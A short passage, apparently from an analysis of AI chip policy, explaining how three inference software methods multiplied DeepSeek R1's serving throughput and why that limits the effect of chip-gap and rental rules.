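Software can also make a gap in chips look irrelevant to a company with a fixed amount of work. In SemiAnalysis's tests of DeepSeek's R1 model, three software methods raised the output of a single B300 from about 1,000 tokens a second to about 14,000. The methods spread the model's experts over many chips, use separate chips for reading prompts and writing answers, and have the model predict several tokens at once. American companies know these methods too, so the methods do not close a 12-fold gap in chips. But a Chinese company that adopted all three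 could serve 14 times as many people as before with the chips it already had, and a rule on renting would not change that.
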